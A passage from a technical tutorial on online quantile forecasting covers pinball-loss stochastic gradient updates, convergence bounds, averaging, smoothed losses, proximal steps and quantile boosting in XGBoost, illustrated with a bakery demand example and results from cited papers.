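|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | +9 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 84 | −1 | 98 |
| 3 | 98 | 97 | −1 | 97 |
| 4 | 97 | 130 | +9 | 106 |
| 5 | 106 | 92 | −1 | 105 |

Demand exceeded the forecast by 5 loaves on day 1 and by 33 on day 4, but the forecast rose by 9 both times because the update depends only on whether demand is above or below the forecast. The bakery needs to store only the current forecast.

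The average step from a forecast q is −η(F(q) − τ), which is zero at the true quantile.

In linear quantile regression, the forecast is a sum of explanatory variables x multiplied by coefficients β. By the chain rule, each coefficient moves by the same amount as before times its own variable:

- if the outcome is above the forecast, add ητx to β;
- otherwise, subtract η(1 − τ)x.

The earlier median line, 50 + 10 × stalls, forecasts 70 loaves for a day with two market stalls. If demand is 85, an update with τ = 0.5 and η = 1 raises the intercept by 0.5 to 50.5 and the coefficient on stalls by 0.5 × 2 = 1 to 11, so the forecast for two stalls becomes 72.5. On a day with ten stalls, a forecast that was too low would lead to an update that raises the forecast for ten stalls by 50.5 loaves. Extreme values of the explanatory variables can therefore disrupt the method, even though extreme outcomes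 cannot, and theorems about the method usually restrict how often extreme explanatory values occur.

### A bound that needs no derivative

A short proof shows that the method works for any convex loss with bounded subgradients. Let D be the distance between the first forecast and the true quantile q*. Let G be the largest possible size of a subgradient, which is max(τ, 1 − τ) for the pinball loss. If gₜ is the subgradient on day t, the update is qₜ₊₁ = qₜ − ηgₜ, and expanding the square gives

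(qₜ₊₁ − q*)² = (qₜ − q*)² − 2ηgₜ(qₜ − q*) + η²gₜ².

The subgradient inequality, applied at the point q*, gives

gₜ(qₜ − q*) ≥ ρ(yₜ − qₜ) − ρ(yₜ − q*).

A proof for smooth losses would use a derivative only in this line, where the inequality holds because a convex function's graph lies on or above its tangents. The same inequality holds for any subgradient, so the bound is the same whichever subgradient is used at zero error.

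Substituting this line into the expansion and rearranging gives

2η × (loss of qₜ − loss of q*) ≤ (qₜ − q*)² − (qₜ₊₁ − q*)² + η²G².

When these inequalities are added up over T days, each squared distance cancels with the next, except for the first and the last. The last enters with a minus sign, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. Dividing by 2η leaves

total excess loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

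A small step size makes the first term large, because the forecast takes long to arrive. A large one makes the second term large, because the forecast keeps overshooting. The two are equal at η = D/(G√T), and dividing by T then gives

average excess loss ≤ DG/√T.

The argument so far does not require the outcomes to be random. The forecast for day t depends only on earlier outcomes, so if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, its expected loss that day is L(qₜ). The bound then limits how far the average expected loss exceeds the minimum. Because L is convex, the same bound applies to the average of all T forecasts.

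If the bakery starts 10 loaves from the true 0.9-quantile and runs the method for 900 days, the bound is 10 × 0.9/30 = 0.3, with a step size of 0.37. Halving the bound takes four times as many days. In practice nobody knows D, but a rough guess is good enough because using twice the ideal step size raises the bound by only 25%.

### Why a constant step size leaves the forecast fluctuating

Suppose demand is exactly 100 loaves every day. Gradient descent on half the squared error moves the forecast by η times the error. With η = 0.1, a forecast that starts at 90 moves to 91, then 91.9, and approaches 100 in ever smaller steps. The pinball update with τ = 0.9 and η = 1, also starting at 90, rises by 0.9 a day to 100.8, falls by 0.1 a day to 99.9, and then rises to 100.8 again. It repeats this cycle forever because its steps don't shrink near the optimum.

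With random outcomes, squared error does not settle either. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the exact result for a quadratic loss with curvature c whose gradients include independent normal noise of variance σ². With a constant step size, the distribution of the distance from the optimum approaches a normal one with mean zero and variance

ησ² / (c(2 − ηc)).

For squared error, the noise comes from variation in the outcomes, so it vanishes when they stop varying. Each pinball step, however, has size ητ or η(1 − τ) regardless of how much the outcomes vary.

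Fixed steps also slow progress when the forecast is far from the optimum, where squared error would give large steps. At τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a forecast that starts 90 loaves too low needs at least 1,000 days to reach the quantile, and one that starts 90 loaves too high needs at least 9,000. However, fixed steps also prevent a single extreme outcome from moving the forecast far.

### The distribution around the quantile

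The size of the fluctuations follows from a rough calculation. Close to q*, the average step is about −ηf(q − q*), where f is the density of the outcome at the quantile. The random part of the step has variance η²τ(1 − τ). If the variance v of the forecast has stopped changing, it must satisfy

v = (1 − ηf)²v + η²τ(1 − τ).

Solving for v gives the quadratic formula again, with f as the curvature and τ(1 − τ) as the noise. For small η it is

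v ≈ ητ(1 − τ)/(2f).

A sample quantile from n outcomes has a variance of about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). The two are equal at n = 2/(ηf), so a constant step size gives the forecast the precision of a sample of that size, however long the method runs. For a standard normal outcome and η = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Level | Density f | Standard deviation of the forecast | Equivalent sample size | Steps to shrink a small initial error by 63% |
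|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.056 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.051 | 1,140 | 570 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 7,500 | 3,750 |

Even after a million outcomes, the median forecast is only as accurate as the sample median of about 500 outcomes. Dividing the step size by ten raises that number to about 5,000, but the method then takes ten times as long to recover from a bad start or follow a changing quantile.

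The calculation treats a process that moves in jumps as if it were smooth. In 2025, Wei and colleagues made it rigorous by treating the forecasts as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. They write the level as a fraction in lowest terms. If the level is 9/10, for example, each step is either 9η/10 up or η/10 down, so the forecast stays on a grid with spacing η/10. When the forecast is far above the quantile, most outcomes fall below it, and when it is far below, most fall above it, so the average step moves it back towards the quantile. From this they prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, one that a further step leaves unchanged.

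Because nine steps down undo one step up, the forecast can return to a grid point only after a multiple of ten steps. Its distribution therefore cycles instead of converging, unless the starting point is random. As η shrinks, the stationary distribution approaches a normal distribution with the variance above. For the median, the stationary distribution has an explicit form because each step goes to a neighbouring grid point. In the long run, the forecast moves from any point to the next as often as it moves back, which determines all the probabilities.

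The proof covers only rational levels. At an irrational level such as 1/√2, the forecast never returns to a value it has left, and the values it can reach lie arbitrarily close together, so theorems about chains on a grid do not apply. Wei and colleagues conjecture that the stationary distributions at nearby rational levels converge to the correct one for the irrational level. This gap hardly matters in practice, since people ask for rational levels like 0.9 or 0.975. Wei and colleagues' 2026 paper proves the normal limit for every level, but it lets the step size shrink as the number of outcomes grows, so it does not cover irrational levels with a fixed step size.

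The 2025 paper also tests 95% confidence intervals based on the normal limit, with the density estimated as the data arrive. The targets were the 0.75-quantiles of a skewed distribution, Beta(2, 3), and of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Over 500 runs per setting, the intervals contained the true quantile between 92.4% and 96.2% of the time in all but one of 32 cases. The exception was the Cauchy distribution with the smallest step size, 0.001, after 50,000 outcomes, where coverage was 85.8%. The density at that quantile is only 0.08, so an initial error takes about 12,600 steps to shrink by 63%, and the starting point was probably still affecting the estimate. After 200,000 outcomes, coverage was 96.0%.

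### How density at the quantile permits faster rates

The bound of order 1/√T holds even if the expected loss has a sharp corner or a long flat stretch. When the outcome has a positive density f at the quantile, the expected loss has second derivative f there, and with this curvature, shrinking steps can give faster convergence.

Suppose F(q) differs from τ by at least c times the distance from q to q*. Let eₜ be the expected squared distance on day t. The expansion from the proof then gives

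eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2ηc)eₜ + η²G².

The curvature shrinks the old error by a fixed proportion, and the noise adds a term in η². With the step size 1/(ct) on day t, the inequality becomes

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2/t)eₜ + G²/(c²t²).

By induction, eₜ ≤ G²/(c²t) from the third day on. Near the quantile, the excess loss is about half the density times the squared distance, so it falls like 1/t instead of 1/√t.

However, c is unknown. If bread demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, the density at the 0.9-quantile is about 0.0175 per loaf, and the ideal step size is about 57/t. With a step size of 1/t, a small initial error would shrink by only about a fifth in a million days.

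The assumption about c also cannot hold everywhere, because F(q) never differs from τ by more than 1. Far from the quantile, the pull back towards it has a roughly constant strength. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD*, deal with this by measuring progress differently in the two regions. Near the target they track the squared distance. Further out they track an exponential function of the distance, because subtracting a fixed amount from the distance reduces its exponential by a fixed proportion. Progress is then proportional in both regions. Their results for quantile regression cover three kinds of step size:

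| Step size at step n | Mean squared error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| constant η | falls geometrically to order η | goes no lower |
| a/(n + k) | order 1/n | a must be large enough |
| a/(n + k)^ξ, with ξ between 0 and 1 | order 1/n^ξ | slower than 1/n |

The last option is the safest for someone who knows little about the density, since its rate does not depend on a. To check this rate, Zhang and colleagues estimated a 0.75-quantile regression with Cauchy noise, starting 40 units from the truth. With ξ set to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the distance from the truth fell at about the predicted rate, n to the power −ξ/2. But the faster rates for larger ξ appeared only after about 100 million steps, so the ξ with the best long-run rate may be a poor choice for a short record.

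The usual proof doesn't establish whether stochastic subgradient descent with a constant step size settles into a stationary distribution for quantile regression. The proof breaks because a tiny change in the coefficients can flip an outcome from one side of the forecast to the other.

### A schedule in two phases

A method can also change its step-size rule on the way. Shen, Xia and Zhou (2024), in *Online Quantile Regression*, propose such a schedule for regression with d coefficients:

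1. While the coefficients are far from the truth, the step size is proportional to the remaining distance divided by d. The error then falls geometrically, and this phase takes on the order of d × log(initial distance/noise) steps.
2. Once the distance is comparable to the typical size of the noise, the step size switches to a constant divided by (t + Cd), where t counts the steps of this phase and C is another constant. The squared error then falls like d/t, the best possible rate even for a method that can revisit all the data.

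Regret is the cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed coefficients. Under this schedule it is at most of order

d × initial distance + d × log(1 + T/(Cd)).

The logarithm comes from summing excess losses of order d/t. The initial error adds a term that does not grow with T, whereas in earlier bounds it multiplied the logarithm.

The assumptions are fairly strict. The explanatory variables must be jointly normal with mean zero, which taken literally rules out an intercept. The noise must have a density that is bounded everywhere and stays above some positive level around the quantile, and it must satisfy a moment condition slightly stronger than a finite mean. The probability that the error bound fails shrinks exponentially with the number of coefficients d, so the guarantee is of little use when d is 1 or 2.

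The ideal step size in the first phase also depends on the unknown distance to the true coefficients. Shen and colleagues instead used preset step sizes in their simulations, each 1 − 0.5/d times the previous one. With 100 coefficients, very heavy-tailed noise and 100,000 observations, the estimates kept improving under the two-phase schedule. With a constant step size, they stopped improving at about the accuracy the two-phase schedule reached by the end of its first phase. Steps proportional to 1/t from the start did much worse than either.

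They also compared the one-pass method with ordinary quantile regression on the full data set. With 20,000 observations, the full fit was more accurate. With 50,000, it was only slightly more accurate and took about 520 seconds, while the one-pass method took about 30. The full fit is probably still the better choice for a data set that fits in memory and needs only one fit.

### Averaging the forecasts

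One can report the average of all forecasts so far instead of the latest one. This is called Ruppert–Polyak averaging, after work by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992. Averaging helps because the forecasts fluctuate on both sides of the quantile, so much of the fluctuation cancels.

If the step sizes are proportional to 1/n^ξ, with ξ between ½ and 1, averaging the forecasts removes the need to know the density. Zhang and colleagues show that if the density is continuous, the averaged forecast has a mean squared error of τ(1 − τ)/(nf²) plus smaller terms. A sample quantile computed from all n outcomes has the same leading term. For the normal median and 10,000 outcomes, the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.0125, compared with 0.056 for the latest forecast under a constant step size of 0.01.

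Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the forecasts share. With a constant step size, the average step is zero in the long run, so the average of F(q) over the fluctuating forecasts equals τ. If the density is increasing at the quantile, F curves upwards there. An upward fluctuation then raises F by more than an equal downward one lowers it, and the forecasts must lie slightly too low on average to compensate. Their mean error is about

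−ηf′τ(1 − τ)/(4f²),

where f′ is the slope of the density at the quantile. With decaying steps this bias fades, but not always quickly.

Forecasters usually work with outcomes that depend on earlier ones, which adds another source of bias. *Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence* (Li, Lei and Wu, 2026) analyses data in which observations are dependent only if they are close together in time. Recent outcomes have moved the forecast, and if they also affect how likely the next outcome is to fall near the forecast, the updates are biased in a fixed direction. In one example, at level 0.25, running the same series backwards cuts the bias to a third, although the backward series has the same quantiles and the same autocorrelations of the above-or-below indicator.

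For step sizes proportional to 1/n^0.75, the bias of the average in that example is 4.5% of its standard deviation after 48,000 observations. With an exponent of 0.55, it stays above 21% from 3,000 to a million observations. An exponent near ½ is therefore risky for confidence intervals, because they would miss mostly on one side. Li and colleagues also test comparing each outcome with an older forecast that recent data have not affected. This removes the bias due to dependence but can increase the total bias, because the two biases sometimes partly cancel.

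### Averaging with a constant step size

When forecasts are averaged, a small constant step size keeps the long-run bias low, but the average includes many early forecasts that are still far off. A large constant step size reduces the number of these forecasts but increases the long-run bias. Wei and colleagues' paper of October 2026 gives an example where no constant step size up to 0.1 avoids both problems.

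The outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with F(z) = z², so the median is 0.707, and the first forecast is 0. Both sources of bias are easy to approximate:

- While the forecast climbs from 0, its average change per step is η(½ − q²). Adding up the gaps to the median along this path gives ln 2/η, which contributes −ln 2/(ηn) to the average of n forecasts.
- At the median, the density is √2 and its slope is 2, so the long-run bias is −η/16.

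Both are negative, so they cannot cancel. Their sum is smallest in size at η = 3.3/√n, where it is about −0.42/√n. The standard deviation of a sample median is 0.35/√n here, so the bias is larger than the random error. More data does not reduce the bias relative to the random error, because both shrink at the same rate. Wei and colleagues prove a weaker but exact result, that the bias exceeds 0.1/√n in size for every n and every constant step size up to 0.1.

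Suffix averaging reduces the effect of the starting forecast by discarding the early forecasts and averaging the rest. Suppose n is 10,000 and the average leaves out the first 1,000 forecasts. With η = 0.01, the effect of the start has practically vanished by then. The remaining bias is about 0.0006, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0037. Discarding a tenth of the forecasts raises the variance by a factor of 10/9, but this increase becomes negligible if the discarded share shrinks as n grows.

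The step size stays constant within each run, but it still has to fall faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so a user needs a rough idea of n in advance. Wei and colleagues prove a normal approximation for the suffix average in quantile regression, with an explicit bound on its error. They require only that the explanatory variables have a finite fourth moment, a much weaker condition than normality.

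### Experiments with suffix averaging

Wei and colleagues tested the method at level 0.5 on simulated regressions in which every true coefficient was 1 and the explanatory variables and noise were standard normal. They ran 10,000 replications with 20 explanatory variables, a million observations and η = 0.01. The errors of the last iterate and of the suffix average, which left out the first tenth of the run, closely followed the predicted normal distributions. The predicted standard deviation of each estimated coefficient is 0.056 for the last iterate and 0.0013 for the suffix average.

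To build confidence intervals, they split the data into six streams, computed a suffix average on each, and formed an ordinary t-interval from the six averages. This avoids estimating the density. The comparison method, random scaling, builds its intervals from a single averaged run with decaying steps. The table gives the results at the end of the largest runs, with 1,000 replications for the 95% intervals and 10,000 for the 99% intervals. "Success rate" is the share of intervals that contained the true coefficient.

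| Variables, observations | Target | Success rate, six streams | Success rate, random scaling | Mean length, six streams | Mean length, random scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 3 million | 95% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 1,500, 10 million | 95% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 500, 3 million | 99% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 1,500, 10 million | 99% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.004 | 0.009 |

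The six-stream intervals are shorter and closer to their targets. With 20 variables and 500,000 observations, they also took only 0.03 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for a bootstrap based on a smoothed loss and 4.6 seconds for standard quantile regression.

These simulations are a favourable case for a constant step size. The normal density's derivative f′ is zero at the median, so the leading term of the long-run bias disappears. A 0.9-quantile or a skewed outcome would be a harder test. Random scaling also used only one decay schedule, with steps proportional to 1/n^0.501, taken from the paper that proposed the method. Another schedule might have narrowed the gap.

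Wei and colleagues also applied their method to the hourly wages of 715,103 American workers from 2017 to 2023, at nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The estimated wage advantage of union members was largest at the low quantiles and shrank towards the high ones, in line with earlier evidence that unions narrow the spread of wages.

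## Smoothing, linear programming and proximal steps

A plain subgradient step moves the forecast equally far whether the forecast missed by one loaf or fifty, so it can overshoot the outcome. To avoid this, one can smooth the loss by rounding off its kink so that the slope changes gradually, fit the whole data set at once with a linear program, or use proximal steps, which still update after each outcome but stop at the outcome when they would otherwise pass it.

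### Smoothing the kink

Convolution smoothing replaces the loss at each error with an average of the losses at nearby errors:

ρₕ(u) = E[ρ(u + hV)].

V is random noise whose density K, the kernel, is symmetric around zero. The bandwidth h sets how wide a range the average covers. The smoothed loss is still convex, because an average of convex functions is convex. Horowitz's older method (1998) instead smooths the indicator in u(τ − 1(u < 0)). *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the resulting loss may not be convex.

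The derivatives of the smoothed loss in the forecast q are

- slope: P(y + hV ≤ q) − τ;
- second derivative: K((q − y)/h)/h.

With smoothing, an outcome near the forecast counts as partly above it and partly below it. An exact tie counts as half of each, so the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is ½ − τ.

With a uniform kernel, V is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The smoothed loss is then (u² + h²)/(4h) + (τ − ½)u for errors of size up to h, and equals the pinball loss for larger errors.

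The Huber-type quantile loss rounds off the kink differently. It is named after Peter Huber, who introduced the symmetric version in 1964. With a weight w of τ for positive errors and 1 − τ for negative ones, the loss is

- w × u²/(2h) if |u| ≤ h;
- w × (|u| − h/2) if |u| > h.

At the median, this differs from uniform smoothing only by the constant h/4. At other levels the slopes differ too.

| Error u | Slope in q, uniform smoothing | Second derivative | Slope in q, Huber-type | Second derivative |
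|---|---|---|---|---|
| above h | −τ | 0 | −τ | 0 |
| 0 to h | ½ − τ − u/(2h) | 1/(2h) | −τu/h | τ/h |
| −h to 0 | ½ − τ − u/(2h) | 1/(2h) | −(1 − τ)u/h | (1 − τ)/h |
| below −h | 1 − τ | 0 | 1 − τ | 0 |

Suppose the forecast at level 0.9 is 100 loaves, h is 10 and demand is 104. The slope is −0.9 for the pinball loss, −0.6 with uniform smoothing and −0.36 for the Huber-type loss.

### Smoothing moves the minimum

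The expected smoothed loss, E[ρ(Y + hV − q)], is the expected pinball loss for the noisy outcome Y + hV. Its minimizer is therefore the τ-quantile of Y + hV, not of Y.

For an exponential outcome with mean 1, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t). With a uniform kernel, the best forecast is the q at which the average of F between q − h and q + h equals τ. When q is at least h, this gives

q = −ln(1 − τ) + ln(sinh(h)/h), where sinh(h) = (e^h − e^(−h))/2.

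At τ = 0.9 the first term is the true quantile, 2.303. With h = 1 the second term is 0.161, so the target moves to 2.464. The table also gives the minimum of the Huber-type loss.

| h | Target, uniform smoothing | Coverage | Target, Huber-type | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.304 | 90.0% | 2.263 | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.344 | 90.4% | 2.126 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 2.464 | 91.5% | 2.002 | 86.5% |

The two biases have opposite signs here and shrink at different rates. The bias from convolution smoothing is about −κh²f′/(2f), where κ is the variance of V (1/3 for the uniform kernel), f is the density at the quantile, and f′ is the slope of the density there. Halving h cuts this bias to about a quarter. The density usually falls at high quantiles and rises at low ones, so smoothing tends to make intervals too wide.

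For the Huber-type loss, the bias is about −(τ − ½)h whatever the distribution, so halving h only halves the bias. This bias pulls high and low quantiles towards the middle. At the true 0.9-quantile, outcomes just above and just below it are about equally common, and the loss reduces the slope for both. But the outcomes above have nine times the weight, so the upward pull weakens more than the downward pull.

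He et al. show that the main part of the convolution bias in a regression affects only the intercept if the explanatory variables have mean zero and the density at the quantile and its slope are the same for all values of those variables. *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that this suits variable selection, which depends on the other coefficients. A forecaster also needs the intercept, because an error in it shifts every forecast.

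### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth h has to shrink as data accumulate. For a regression with p coefficients and n observations, He and colleagues bound the error of the smoothed estimate by a sampling term of order √(p/n) plus a bias term of order h². If h shrinks faster than (p/n)^¼, the bias becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. But h should not fall below the order of √(p/n), because only outcomes within about h of the forecast contribute curvature, and a very narrow band contains too few of them.

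For a related model, He and colleagues suggest a bandwidth h of order (p/n)^(2/5). With p = 20 coefficients, n = 100,000 observations and all constants set to 1, h is about 0.033. The bias term is then 0.001 and the sampling term is 0.014.

One can choose h by cross-validation, by fitting the model with several bandwidths on part of the data and comparing the forecasts on the rest. Luo, Wu and Wu (2026) do this for neural networks in *ConquerNet*. They compare the forecasts using the plain pinball loss, which is the right choice because the smoothed loss has a different target for each bandwidth.

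### Why not to score with a smoothed loss

The same shift makes a smoothed loss unsuitable for evaluating quantile forecasts. In the exponential example, a forecaster who knows the distribution and faces the Huber-type loss with h = 1 should report 2.002, although the 0.9-quantile is 2.303. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the minimiser of this loss a Huber functional. It is the forecast q that satisfies

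τ × E[shortfall, capped at h] = (1 − τ) × E[overshoot, capped at h].

The Huber functional approaches the quantile as h shrinks to zero, and it approaches the expectile, an asymmetric version of the mean, as h grows without limit.

Some users may prefer a Huber functional. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had never told its forecasters which feature of the temperature distribution to report. Taggart describes how a team there judged that the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and would prefer errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error violates the first preference, and squared error violates the second. The team chose the symmetric Huber loss with h = 3 because it satisfies both.

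*Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2025) likewise trains networks to predict Huber functionals as targets in their own right. Someone who wants a quantile can still train with a smoothed loss, but should score the forecasts with a loss that is consistent for that quantile.

### Solving the batch problem exactly

For linear quantile regression on a fixed data set, one can avoid both the bias and the choice of bandwidth. Split each error into a positive part u⁺ and a negative part u⁻, neither of which may be below zero. The problem is then to choose the coefficients β and the parts to

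minimise Σ (τuᵢ⁺ + (1 − τ)uᵢ⁻)

subject to yᵢ = xᵢ·β + uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻, uᵢ⁺ ≥ 0 and uᵢ⁻ ≥ 0 for every observation i.

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. If both parts of an error were positive, reducing each by the same small amount would still satisfy the constraint and would lower the objective. At least one part is therefore zero at the optimum, and the objective equals the pinball loss.

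Every linear program has a companion, its dual. Here the dual assigns a number dᵢ to each observation and asks for the largest value of

Σ yᵢdᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢdᵢ = 0 and τ − 1 ≤ dᵢ ≤ τ.

Each dᵢ is the negative of a subgradient of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast. For the four days with market stalls, the best median line had ties on the first and last days. The dual values are −1/6, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/6, so Σ yᵢdᵢ is 10, which equals the line's total pinball loss. Because ρ(u) ≥ du for every allowed d, no line can have a total loss below any allowed value of the dual, so this line is optimal. Solving the program also gives the value of dᵢ needed at each tie.

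Large fits take a lot of time and memory. For n observations and p coefficients, He and colleagues cite an average running time of order n^(1+α) p³ log n for a leading algorithm, with α between 0 and ½, so doubling the number of coefficients makes a fit take about eight times as long. Their example uses US share returns, with 920 explanatory variables and 2 million training observations. The table of variables alone fills about 15 gigabytes at standard precision, and they warn that the usual solver may run out of memory or take too long on a personal computer. Confidence intervals from resampling can require thousands of such fits.

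Xuming He and colleagues instead minimise the smoothed loss by gradient descent, with step sizes estimated from the change between successive gradients. For a few dozen variables and some tens of thousands of observations, the linear program is usually the better choice because it is exact and has nothing to tune. It suits a stream of data less well, since each new outcome changes the program. It also does not apply to neural networks, whose forecasts are not linear in their parameters.

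### Steps that stop at the outcome

A proximal step chooses the next forecast by balancing the loss on the latest outcome against the distance moved:

qₜ₊₁ = the q that minimises ρ(yₜ − q) + (q − qₜ)²/(2η).

Suppose the outcome is above the current forecast. As long as q is below yₜ, the slope of this expression is −τ + (q − qₜ)/η, which is zero at q = qₜ + ητ. If that point is below the outcome, it is the minimum. Otherwise the minimum is at the outcome itself, where the subdifferential of the loss is a whole interval and contains the value that balances the second term. The case of an outcome below the forecast works the same way, so the rule is

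- if yₜ ≥ qₜ, raise the forecast by ητ or by yₜ − qₜ, whichever is smaller;
- if yₜ < qₜ, lower it by η(1 − τ) or by qₜ − yₜ, whichever is smaller.

Here are the bakery's five days again, with τ = 0.9, η = 10 and a starting forecast of 90.

| Day | Demand | Next forecast, plain step | Next forecast, proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| 2 | 84 | 98 | 94 |
| 3 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 130 | 106 | 106 |
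| 5 | 92 | 105 | 105 |

On day 1, the plain step overshoots demand by 4 loaves, while the proximal step stops at 95. On day 4, demand is far enough from the forecast that both steps have full length.

In a regression, the cap also limits how far extreme explanatory variables can move the forecast. The median line 50 + 10 × stalls forecasts 150 loaves for ten stalls. If demand is 160, a plain step with η = 1 raises that forecast by 50.5 loaves. The proximal step raises it by 10, to 160, changing the intercept to about 50.1 and the coefficient on stalls to 10.99.

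Karampatziakis and Langford reached the same rule from a different starting point. They wanted an example with importance weight 20 to have the same effect as 20 identical examples. Multiplying the subgradient by 20 can move the forecast far past the outcome. With τ = 0.9 and η = 1, for example, a forecast of 90 and an outcome of 95 give a new forecast of 108. They therefore split the update into smaller and smaller steps and took the limit. For the pinball loss, the forecast then moves at a constant rate until it reaches the outcome, 95, and stays there. This matches the proximal step with η multiplied by the weight. For squared error, the two methods differ slightly.

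The rule was also tested with all weights equal to 1 on four text classification tasks. Of the 198 step-size schedules tried with the pinball loss at level 0.5, 36.1% came within 0.001 of the best schedule's accuracy with the capped step, compared with 5.3% with plain steps. With the best schedule for each method, plain steps were slightly more accurate on three of the four tasks, so the capped step's advantage is that it needs less tuning. These tests measured classification accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about quantile forecasts.

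If demand is 100 loaves every day, the proximal forecast reaches 100 and stays there, whereas the plain one cycles around it. When demand varies, the proximal forecast keeps moving, because the cap stops a step at that day's demand, not at the quantile. With small steps, the cap rarely applies. For a standard normal outcome at τ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, it shortens only about one step in 570 near the quantile. The forecast therefore fluctuates almost as much as with plain steps, and reducing the fluctuation still requires shrinking steps or averaging.

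The cap also adds a small bias. At high quantile levels it shortens upward steps more than downward ones, which lowers the forecast by about η(τ − ½) on average. In this example that is 0.004, small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.05. But unlike plain steps, proximal steps do not keep the long-run average of F(q) at exactly τ.

### Boosted trees and the missing second derivative

Gradient boosting builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. XGBoost, a widely used library for this, approximates the loss with a quadratic function. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, give the resulting correction for the cases in one leaf of a tree:

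leaf value = −(sum of slopes) / (sum of second derivatives + λ),

where λ is a penalty on large corrections.

The second derivative of the pinball loss is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Suppose a leaf contains 100 days, with demand above the forecast on 95 and below it on 5. At τ = 0.9, the slopes add up to −85. The formula divides by zero if λ = 0. If λ = 1, it raises the forecast by 85 loaves, or by 850 if the leaf contains ten times as many days in the same proportions.

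According to *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (Yao and Franklin, 2026), XGBoost's built-in quantile option avoids this by setting each second derivative to the case's weight, which is 1 by default. At a tie it uses the slope 1 − τ. The correction for the 100 days is then 85/101, or 0.84 loaves, whether demand was 2 or 200 loaves above the forecast. *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control* (2020) notes that a method using only first derivatives in effect fits a classifier to the signs of the errors. Sluijterman and colleagues report that XGBoost also uses line searches, which can restore the missing scale. The value that minimises the pinball loss in a leaf is the τ-quantile of the errors there.

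Another option is to give XGBoost a smoothed loss. The Huber-type loss still has no second derivative beyond h, so Sluijterman and colleagues found that it needs a large λ, which makes learning slow. They propose the arctan pinball loss,

(τ − ½ + arctan(u/s)/π)u + s/π,

whose second derivative, (2/(πs))(1 + (u/s)²)⁻², falls off slowly. For s = 0.1 and an error of 2 standard deviations, it is about 0.00004, roughly 1,900 times that of a logistic kernel with the same bandwidth. That is still small enough to produce enormous corrections, so they also cap each one at 0.5 standard deviations.

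This second derivative is positive and integrates to 1, so it is a kernel. The arctan loss is therefore a case of convolution smoothing with heavy-tailed noise, and it has the same kind of bias.

### Smoothed against exact training

Yao and Franklin compared these losses on simulated air pollution at 50 sites and on real measurements from 53 sites in northern California in 2018, a year of severe wildfires. They predicted each site from a model trained on the others. The model's trees use the same splits for all quantile levels. "Crossing" in the table is the share of cases in which at least one pair of neighbouring quantiles was in the wrong order.

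| Training loss | Smoothing | CRPS, simulated | Crossing | CRPS, real | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in pinball | none | 2.72 | 12% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Huber-type | 0.1 | 2.77 | 15% | 2.65 | 75% |
| Huber-type | 1.0 | 2.83 | 1% | 1.21 | 4% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 2.74 | 1% | 1.20 | 2% |
| Arctan | 0.5 | 3.24 | 0% | 1.79 | 0% |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.1 | 2.75 | 3% | 2.53 | 57% |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.5 | 2.79 | 0% | 1.36 | 0% |

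Yao and Franklin recommend convolution smoothing, but the built-in loss had the lowest CRPS on both data sets. Smoothing mainly reduced quantile crossing, which sorting the quantiles also fixes. For 90% intervals on the simulated data, the built-in loss had the best interval score, 49.5, but its coverage was only 86%. Smoothing with a Laplace kernel gave 91% coverage and a score of 50.3. The Huber-type loss gave 73% coverage and a score of 55.7, which is consistent with its bias towards the middle.

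The results for neural networks are more favourable to smoothing. Luo and colleagues trained networks of two shapes on three kinds of simulated data at five quantile levels, with 50 runs per setting, and measured the mean squared distance from the true quantile. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel beat the plain pinball loss in 23 of the 30 settings with 10,000 training cases, and in 13 with 1,000 cases. Training with a smoothed loss generally took about 80% as long as with the plain loss. On real data the differences were tiny. For the 0.05-quantile of men's body mass index, smoothing reduced the pinball loss on held-out cases from 0.5231 to 0.5217.

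Luo and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the missing derivative at zero error. This explanation is doubtful because the simulated outcomes are continuous, so errors of exactly zero almost never occur. In one group of settings with 10,000 cases, the bandwidth was only 0.001, so smoothing noticeably changed the slope for well under 1% of outcomes near the true quantile. Yet the mean squared error at the median still fell from 0.0145 to 0.0128. Some other difference in training may account for part of the improvement.

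## Learning the weights of a combined forecast

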